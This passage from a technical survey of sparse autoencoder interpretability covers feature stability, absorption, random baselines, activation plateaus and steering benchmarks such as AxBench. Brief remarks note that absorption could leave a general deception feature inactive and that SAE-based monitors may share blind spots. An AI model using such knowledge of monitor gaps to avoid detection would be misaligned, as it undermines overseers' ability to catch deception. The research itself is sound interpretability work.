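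If the explanation is right, a lasting name for such a feature should refer to a group of features, with the individual member treated as arbitrary. Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But the damage was averaged over ordinary text, where a feature for a rare and dangerous topic would also have little effect, so this result isn't enough reason to ignore unstable features.

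### Which features are likely to last

Stable features tend to be easier to interpret. In *Unstable Features*, 4.5 times as many stable features as unstable ones had a perfect automatic interpretability score, and GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy using only their labels. Paulo and Belrose also found higher average scores for features that appeared in more runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, similarly reports that frequent and semantically clear features tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot.

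A high-scoring label is still weak evidence that a feature will reappear after retraining. One of Paulo and Belrose's features was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature matched to it in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Label scores also depend on how researchers compute them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices such as the text corpus and prompt wording together account for more variation in scores than the type of SAE does.

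Training many SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability in a single run. The best sign was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. They scored each sign by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. On Pythia-70m, crowding alone scored 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often the feature is active. A classifier that used six such statistics scored 0.869.

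Lim and colleagues found that crowded features were the stable ones across retraining. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose different directions. They then checked whether crowded features matched more often only because they had more candidates to match. This does not appear to explain the result, since matched features were active on the same tokens (median correlation 0.90), while the second-best candidates had almost no correlation.

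These accuracy figures somewhat overstate how well the classifier works, because Lim and colleagues left out the hard cases, features that reappeared in some runs but not others. Every run also saw the data in the same order, which probably makes matches easier to find. The classifier needed new scaling before it worked on GPT-2, where it scored 0.772. Crowding seems good enough for choosing which features to examine first, but an important rule is worth checking with a second training run.

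### Larger dictionaries split and recombine features

Changing the size of the dictionary alters the features in more systematic ways. In a larger dictionary, a broad feature often divides into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a larger dictionary only represents the same information in more detail or also captures new information. They inserted features from a larger SAE for GPT-2 one at a time into a smaller one. Reconstruction usually improved if the feature had no close match in the smaller SAE, and usually got worse if it did, because the same information was then counted twice.

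Both kinds were common. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for "make sure", while the closest feature in a dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Smaller SAEs therefore miss concepts, so a missing feature is not evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Larger SAEs can also merge concepts. If inputs have three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can represent them with six features, two of which are active on a blue square. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination, so that only "blue square" is active. Training for sparsity favours the second arrangement because it needs one active feature instead of two. A rule that requires both "blue" and "square" to be active would then never apply, even to a blue square.

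To see whether real features are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts do not fully account for features such as "Einstein". Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task. A feature such as "Einstein" therefore depends on the dictionary size as well as on the model.

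### Absorption leaves gaps in general features

Splitting is fairly harmless if every part has a clear label, because a rule can list all the parts. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature still works on most examples and fails only where a more specific feature fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones (*A is for Absorption*, 2024).

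The cause is again the reward for sparsity. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" contains s + w, since the word always starts with S. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

| Solution | Active features | Sum of their values |
|---|---|---|
| One feature along s and one along w | 2 | 2 |
| One feature along (s + w)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 |

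Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty counts active features or adds up their values. In a TopK SAE, it frees a slot for another feature. Training therefore leads the "short" feature to absorb the "starts with S" direction and the general feature to stay inactive on that word.

Chanin and colleagues found that feature 6510 of one SAE for Gemma 2 2B looked like a detector for words that start with S, but was inactive on "short", where feature 1085 was active instead. Switching off 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than switching off any other feature. When they removed the "starts with S" component from 1085's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model still had the information that "short" starts with S, but the SAE represented it with feature 1085 instead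 of 6510.

This kind of gap is worse for someone writing a rule than random misses, because a rule based on "starts with S" fails on "short" every time. Similarly, a specific kind of deception might have its own feature and leave the general deception feature inactive. The same problem affects steering, where suppressing the "starts with S" feature does nothing on "short", while amplifying the "short" feature also adds "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, and they doubt that tuning width or sparsity can remove it.

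### Random baselines

All of this assumes that SAE training finds meaningful features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* using artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features. The other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

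For real activations nobody knows the true features, so they compared trained SAEs with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions are random and never change.
- In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder rows are random, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

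The results below are for Gemma 2 2B with about 74,000 features. The detection column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best feature for a concept, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing score is based on copying feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

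| Version | Variance explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. Different versions of the baseline also do best on each task.

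The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. If u is a decoder direction's starting point and y is any direction at right angles to it, then 0.8u + 0.6y has a cosine of 0.8 with u and 0.6 with y. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still point every decoder direction well towards a real feature. This freedom doesn't fully explain the version's scores, because raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced detection only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681.

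Freezing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn, so features can still become good detectors. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. The average score was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Labels describe what activates a feature, so it makes sense that they depend on a trained encoder much more than on a trained decoder.

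SAE features might be meaningful as groups even if single features are not. Korznikov and colleagues respond that people label and steer features one at a time. They also tested classifiers that used five features, and the best baseline's accuracy was still only 3% to 8% lower, in relative terms, than the trained SAE's. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against the method, which seems right. A partly random SAE can produce features with sensible labels and successful edits, so even together these are not enough to show that a feature is a real unit of the model.

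Retraining is a more demanding check, because frozen random decoders have unrelated directions and would almost never match across seeds. In a similar control, *Unstable Features* trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Many features still had high interpretability scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

### Linear probes as concept detectors

To detect a concept that someone can already define, the obvious alternative to a sparse autoencoder feature is a linear probe. It detects the concept when v · h + b is above zero, with v and b learned from labelled examples. The probe's training doesn't reward sparsity, so it creates no pressure to exclude "short".

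Chanin and colleagues compared SAE features with probes at identifying first letters, using Gemma 2 2B and the SAEs that Google DeepMind released for it. For each letter, they took the feature whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. No SAE matched the probe's average score at any layer. Features in sparser SAEs tended to miss many cases, while those in less sparse SAEs tended to give many false alarms.

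First letters are an unusual concept, so results on them might not apply to the detectors people want for safety. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested classifiers built on SAE features across a wide range of labelled datasets and found that they did not consistently beat simpler baselines. In a March 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results, including on detecting harmful intent, and said it was giving SAE research lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite that post as evidence that other methods often outperform SAEs on practical tasks.

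For a rule about a known concept, a probe is therefore the better default, though it needs labelled data and can detect information that the model never uses. A single SAE feature is most useful here as a quick first attempt, and testing it on the labelled examples that would train the probe shows how much it misses.

### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are useful for finding concepts nobody thought to label, which probes can't do. On this view, probes being better at detection is no reason to abandon SAEs, because the comparison only covers concepts that someone has already chosen and labelled.

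Most of the problems above matter less when researchers use SAEs to discover which concepts a model represents. If a feature leads a researcher to suspect that a model represents country names in court citations separately, they can collect examples and test the idea, whether or not a second SAE has the same feature. Seed dependence even helps a little. Paulo and Belrose found that many interpretable features appear in only one run, so researchers would find more candidate concepts from several runs than from one. Gaps from absorption also matter less, because a feature only has to be active often enough for someone to notice the pattern.

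The random baselines remain a concern, because a plausible label can come from an SAE that learned little about the model. Keeping only the features that reappear in a second run is a useful filter, though it also discards some real but rare concepts. *Unstable Features* also describes building a more stable dictionary by pooling the features from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping those that reappear most often and training briefly. On GPT-2, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as a standard SAE.

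The defence also implies that a lasting name, and any rule that uses it, should refer to a written definition of the concept with positive and negative examples, rather than to the feature that led to its discovery. The feature, or a probe trained on the examples, then serves as a replaceable detector that anyone can test again after the next retraining.

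## How the model responds when its activations are moved along a feature

A feature can detect a concept well and still be a poor way to change what a model does. When someone adds a feature's direction to an activation, the later layers can amplify or shrink the change. Researchers study this by moving an activation a measured amount, running the remaining layers and comparing the result with an undisturbed run.

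### Measuring the push and the response

The steering formula h′ = h + α·d usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation. To separate the two, many experiments rotate the activation and keep its length fixed:

h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · u

Here θ is the angle of rotation, and u is the unit vector along the component of d perpendicular to h. If h = (10, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8), adding 5·d to h gives (13, 4), which is 36% longer than h and points 17 degrees away from it. Rotating h by 30 degrees towards d gives (8.66, 5), which still has length 10.

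Researchers usually measure the response as the straight-line distance between the late-layer activations with and without the push. Some instead use KL divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that KL divergence stayed flat and then rose sharply even when they moved activations at the very end of the model, where no later layers remain to absorb the change. Part of any "flat, then steep" curve in KL divergence may therefore come from the measure itself.

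### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, rotated activations near the start of the 12-layer model GPT-2 small towards random directions. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started instead from artificial activations, drawn at random from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately.

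The activation plateau is the range over which later layers hardly respond. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the late-layer distance rises slowly and steadily across this range, then jumps.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gradually moved the activation for one text towards the activation for another. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output stayed close to the first text's output, then jumped and stayed close to the second's. When the two texts ended in "mist" and "dust", the output of a small Qwen2 model changed at a nearly constant rate, as if both texts were in the same stable region. The output of untrained models also changed at a nearly constant rate, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. They saw similar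 results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that each layer of GPT-2 Large flattens the plateaus a little more, so a push near the start of the model has less effect than the same push near the end. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Some pairs of texts showed no plateau.

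Error correction may explain the plateaus. Interference from superposition could accumulate from layer to layer unless the network filters out small values. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random push of length 1 typically changes any given feature by only about 0.016, while a push of the same length along the feature changes it by 1. If the network filters out small values, a random push should need to be much larger than a push along a feature before the network responds.

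### What plateaus mean for steering

Steering within the plateau has little effect, so a failed attempt at low strength is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature. The plateau may also help, because later layers can remove some of steering's small side effects on overlapping features.

The steering strength needed to change the model's behavior varies from feature to feature. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest strength at which steering along a feature raised Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate by ten percentage points. At one layer, 12 of 100 features did not produce that increase at any strength in the range tested.

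The 40-degree threshold from GPT-2 is not general either. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen clearly changed Qwen3-1.7B's answers with strengths of 500 and 1,000, which rotate the activation by roughly 18 and 32 degrees if the feature's direction is at right angles to a typical activation.

Past the plateau, the usable range can be short. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that for two traits, autonomy and deference, the effect of steering grew with strength until the output suddenly collapsed. But behaviour doesn't always show a sharp threshold. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores on five moral themes changed roughly in proportion to steering strength in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both results can be true, because if the output jumps at a different strength for each prompt, the average over many prompts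 will rise smoothly.

#### Landing in the next basin

Beyond the edge of one plateau, there seems to be another. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, call these regions basins because later layers pull nearby activations closer together. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found one basin for complying with a request and another for refusing it. Pushing only the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin made the model refuse, and most of the following tokens landed in that basin without further steering.

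If steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, a fixed strength will fall short for some tokens and overshoot for others. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. For each token, they measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed as they moved the activation, and chose the strength inside the next basin at which that output changed most slowly. The table gives the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was Chinese.

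| Choice of strength | Wikipedia | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Set for each token from the basins | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The method improves on a tuned fixed strength by only 1 point on Wikipedia and 3 on general web text. This is still useful evidence, because the method sets the strength from the shape of the basins, without trying out different outputs. The last row shows that for some tokens, mainly those in the middle of a word, no strength produced Chinese, so strength isn't the only problem. The experiment used the difference between average activations on Chinese and English text as its direction, so it doesn't establish that SAE features would work as well.

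### The alarm about reconstruction errors

Early in 2024, researchers found that replacing a GPT-2 activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. If reconstruction errors were harmless noise, the two replacements should have had similar effects. The result worried people who work on SAEs because SAEs seemed to be systematically losing information that the model needs.

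*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed that much of the gap came from using purely random directions as the baseline. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Purely random directions don't reflect this, and the model responds weakly to them. Lee and Heimersheim therefore generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and pushed along the difference between the two. At layer 6, these pushes changed the predictions about as much as SAE errors of the same size did. At other layers the match was less close, so the better baseline doesn't fully explain the gap.

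The same work weakened Heimersheim and Mendel's finding that the model responds sooner to a push towards another real activation than to a push towards a random one. The direction from the original activation h to a target t is t − h, so moving along it also erases h. Lee and Heimersheim found that this erasure explained much of the effect. When they instead used differences between two unrelated activations, real and artificial activations gave almost the same result. Heimersheim later wrote in a note on the original post that he was less confident in the finding.

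Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations along individual SAE features that were not active on the text. Every set of features they tested had more effect than purely random directions. Some sets had more effect than the better baseline and others had less, with features from sparser SAEs having the most. Having more effect than purely random directions is therefore weak evidence that SAE features matter to the model.

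#### The errors still matter

An error can do a lot of damage even when a realistic push of the same size would do at least as much, as Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 result showed. Shu and colleagues add that nobody has adequately measured how these errors affect the text a model generates.

According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of an SAE's error vector and over 90% of the variation in the error's size. Larger SAEs mostly made large errors on the same texts as smaller ones. A monitor built on SAE features could therefore miss the same things even if it used a larger SAE.

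The standard training loss ignores the model's output, so Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve GPT-2's next-token predictions instead, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. With the same number of active features, these SAEs increased the model's prediction loss less than 45% as much as standard SAEs did. A standard SAE needed about 69 active features per token to match the performance of a new SAE with about 28.

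These SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as standard ones, and the activations after the SAE differed more from the originals, so the model may have reached the same predictions by a different route. Adding a loss term for the later layers' activations largely fixed the second problem. More surprisingly, Lee and Heimersheim found that moving activations along these SAEs' features affected the output no more than moving them along standard SAE features, so preserving a model's predictions with a whole set of features evidently doesn't give each feature a stronger effect on the output.

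Reconstruction quality is also a poor indicator of how predictably features combine. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs on Gemma 3 1B and found almost no correlation (−0.11 to 0.03) between reconstruction error and errors in predicting the effects of combined features. Anyone who wants an SAE for steering should therefore test its features by steering with them.

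### Artificial activations built from features

If an activation is just a sum of features, it should be possible to pick some features, add them up and get something that the model treats like a real activation. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small with three recipes. Each took the feature values from a real activation and assigned them to other features:

- The simplest recipe chose the new features at random.
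- The second replaced each feature with one that is active about equally often.
- The third also copied the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

They then moved real activations towards these artificial ones in steps of 0.5, and recorded where the output changed fastest and how far along the path to the target this happened.

| Target | Steps until the fastest change | Share of the way to the target |
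|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41 | 52% |
| Frequency and angles matched | 43 | 56% |
| Frequency matched | 50 | 57% |
| Features chosen at random | 51 | 55% |
| Random point with matched mean and covariance | 52 | 65% |

Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a "bag" of features, because the recipe that copied angles came closest to real activations. The first column supports this, but the second doesn't, because randomly chosen features did about as well as carefully matched ones when measured as a share of the distance. The matched activations seem to have done better in the first column partly because they were closer to the starting point.

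Better evidence comes from their second test, which started at the artificial activations and pushed away from them. The artificial activations all had weaker plateaus than real ones. The best recipe did about as well as a random point, and the frequency-matched one did worse. But when Giglemiani and colleagues passed a real activation through the SAE, the reconstruction had a plateau, and the output changed fastest after 41.5 steps, almost the same as for the original. So the features can add up to a realistic activation if they are the right ones with the right values, but the recipes didn't capture which features belong together.

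Steering also creates combinations that the model may never have produced on its own. This may be why a sensible feature can have strange effects in an unsuitable context, but Giglemiani and colleagues tested only one early layer of a small model and did not look at the text it generated.

### Does the model treat feature directions as special?

A direction can have a strong effect simply because real activations vary a lot along it. If the model is correcting errors, we should see a more specific effect, with activations leaving the plateau sooner when pushed along one true feature than along a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

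They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and measured the response at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the response exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response that the weaker direction could produce, so both directions reached it. Gemma 2 9B had plateaus, although Janiak and colleagues had described Gemma as an exception.

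Suppose the first direction alone breaks the plateau at angle θ₁ and the second at θ₂. A mixture has shares c₁ and c₂ of the two directions, with c₁² + c₂² = 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted its plateau-breaking angle θ with

(c₁ sin θ / sin θ₁)^p + (c₂ sin θ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

This equation describes a superellipse, a curve that is an ellipse when the exponent p is 2 and bulges towards a rectangle as p grows. Dividing by sin θ₁ and sin θ₂ removes any difference in how sensitive the model is to each direction, so p measures only how mixtures compare with single directions.

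For an even mixture, c₁ and c₂ are both 1/√2. If the two directions have the same threshold, so that θ₁ = θ₂, the equation becomes

2 · (sin θ / (√2 sin θ₁))^p = 1, so sin θ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin θ₁

At p = 2 the factor is 1, and the mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone. As p becomes very large, the factor approaches √2, an angle about 41% larger, because each direction then has to reach its threshold separately. The last column below gives the factor for the average exponents.

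| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra sin θ for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (difference between averages for two kinds of text) | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO (chosen to have the largest effect on later layers) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between random groups of texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Directions of greatest variation (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
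| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

If each of two SAE features breaks the plateau at 30 degrees on its own, an even mixture of them needs about 31.5 degrees. The increase is real but small. In the mixture, each feature contributes only 74% of the push it would need alone. That is much closer to the 71% expected if only the total size of the push mattered than to the 100% expected if each feature had its own threshold, so the two features are far from independent.

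The comparison with differences between random groups of texts is the most convincing part. Those directions come from real activations, like the contrastive ones, except that the texts share no concept, yet their exponent is close to 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, and the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

#### Why an exponent above 2 matters

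With p = 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squares. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, any such sum has at most 4,096 independent directions of sensitivity, however many features go into it, so the model can't be more responsive to every one of 65,000 features than to the mixtures between them. An exponent above 2 removes this limit, so a network that corrects errors in superposition should have an exponent above 2.

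The effect may be small partly because the SAE directions are imperfect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran the same test on a toy network whose true features they knew, and found exponents between 3 and 3.4. When they used directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. An SAE feature that points roughly towards a true feature could therefore have an exponent of 2.28. But the toy network has two layers and an unusual activation function, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on its exact numbers.

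#### Other explanations and the limits of the SAE test

An exponent above 2 doesn't show that SAE features are the model's true features. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They now think a high exponent is probably necessary for a true feature but not sufficient. Contrastive directions, which need no SAE, had exponents at least as high as those of SAE features.

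They also discuss two explanations for plateaus that don't involve correcting errors feature by feature. Training may have made the model robust around the activations it usually produces, as Finlayson and colleagues' basins might suggest. Or real activations may lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and later layers may push stray activations back towards it without using fixed feature directions. Under either explanation, the gap between the exponents for candidate features and random directions would still need explaining. It would be evidence that the model responds differently to some directions, but not that a particular mechanism is responsible.

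The SAE result covers only the 33 most active features of a single SAE with about 16,000, or about 0.2% of the dictionary. A rare feature, such as one for deception or a reasoning strategy, might behave differently. The result also comes from layer 2, which is very early, while people often steer in the middle of a model, where fewer layers remain to dampen the change. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated their experiment at layers 5, 10 and 20 and on five other models, and found exponents consistently above 2, but they did so only for contrastive directions.

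## How well features steer a model's output

Steering strong enough to get past the activation plateau changes what a model writes, but the change may not be the intended one. Steering succeeds when the text expresses the feature's concept, stays fluent and still does what the user asked. Researchers disagree about how often steering with SAE features succeeds, partly because they intervene in different ways and choose features by different rules.

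### Adding, clamping and removing a feature

The basic formula h′ = h + α·d gives every token the same push, whatever value the feature has there. Clamping sets the feature to a fixed value c instead. The researcher encodes the activation, replaces the feature's value z with c, decodes the edited list and adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. Everything except the edited feature cancels out, which leaves

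h′ = h + (c − z)·d

So clamping also moves the activation along d, but by an amount that depends on the feature's current value at each token. With c = 12, the activation moves by 12 at a token where the feature is inactive, and by 3 at a token where its value is already 9.

Some experiments skip the correction for reconstruction error and pass the edited reconstruction straight to the next layer. The error then changes the output too, and its effect is easy to mistake for the effect of steering. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) separates the two effects by comparing interventions that shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

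Setting c = 0 removes the feature, so h′ = h − z·d. This subtracts only the feature's contribution to the SAE's reconstruction. If an activation has a component of 1.6 along d but the feature's value is 1.0, a component of 0.6 remains.

Pushing a feature below zero doesn't reliably produce the opposite concept either. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose features can take negative values. One such feature steered the model's output in both directions, while a pair of ordinary features that looked like opposites did not. But the positive and negative sides of these signed features rarely had meanings a person would call opposites.

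### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AxBench* to compare SAE features with other ways of detecting concepts and controlling a model. For each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features, so every concept already had a matching feature. Most of the other methods were trained on 144 short examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

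In the steering test, the model answers ten ordinary instructions while the researchers push it towards an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero, so a method can't do well by ignoring the concept or repeating it endlessly. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

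The detection column below shows the chance that a text containing the concept gets a higher detection score than a text without it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
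| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAE features were far worse at steering the model's output than prompting or fine-tuning. They also did worse than difference in means, a direction computed only from the average activations on texts with and without the concept. Difference in means won only 59% of its direct comparisons with SAE features, counting each tie as half a win, so the gap between those two methods was smaller than you would expect from their scores.

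Prompting also gained more than SAE steering from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAE score stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. The gap may well be wider in today's far more capable models, because a model that follows instructions better should be easier to control by prompting. However, two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

The last two rows of the table best show the difference between detecting a kind of text and steering a model to produce it. When Wu and colleagues chose each SAE feature by how well it detected the training examples, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Linear probes were among the best detectors but nearly the worst steering directions. A direction can separate two kinds of text very well even if later layers don't use it to produce either kind.

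Wu and colleagues accept that their SAE score partly reflects poor labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the judge checks the output for a concept that the feature does not produce.

### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the benchmark result came largely from steering with the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular tokens.

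The first step in telling these features apart is to apply the logit lens, which treats a feature's decoder direction as if it were the model's final activation and lists the 20 tokens it would favour most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. Beyond this list, computing the score requires only records of where the feature was active.

The output score needs an intervention. Arad and colleagues amplify the feature strongly after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction for the next word. With p for that token's probability, r for its rank and |V| for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they compute

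P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

and the output score is P with steering minus P without it. The rank hardly matters in practice. A token with a probability above 1% must be among the top 100, and Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is almost exactly 1. The score is essentially how much more likely one of the expected words becomes.

In Gemma 2, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the reverse. Features in the middle scored low on both. Few features in any layer scored high on both.

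Steering went wrong with a feature from layer 8 that is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing a phrase that began with "primary". By contrast, a feature from layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 made the model mention hair in an otherwise sensible sentence.

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) describe a similar case in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. One feature is active on the month in dates such as "1st of January", and steering with it makes the model write the digits of years. The label "months" correctly describes where the feature is active, but steering with it makes later layers process the text as if a month had just occurred, and a year usually comes next.

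#### How much better selection helps

Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores improves steering two- to threefold. The improvement is smaller when the comparison is with their own run without the filter:

| Gemma 2 9B, AxBench steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
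| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The rest of the reported gain was present before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have drawn different instructions, or that the judge may be unstable. Because the benchmark score can more than double between two runs of the same method, it is a poor basis for ranking methods with similar scores.

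The filtered scores are also averages over only the features that passed, while LoRA and prompting had to handle every concept, including those whose SAE features the filter removed. The higher average doesn't help someone who needs one of the removed concepts. Still, the output score takes one run of the model per feature and needs no labelled data, so it is an easy way to avoid features that will not work.

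#### Better labels may matter as much

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got good steering results in *Steering LLMs?*, and leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. They labelled SAE features for Gemma 2 9B with tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag if the share of a post's tokens on which it was active predicted whether the post had that tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each of 11 forums and clamped each feature at its own best strength. The steering scores came close to Wu and colleagues' LoRA score but were below the score for prompting.

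This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who gained nothing from choosing features by detection. One possible reason is that Jørgensen and Hansen's matching score weights the false-alarm rate 999 times as heavily as the miss rate, so it favours features that are active almost only on one topic. Such a feature may have a purer direction than one that merely ranks texts well.

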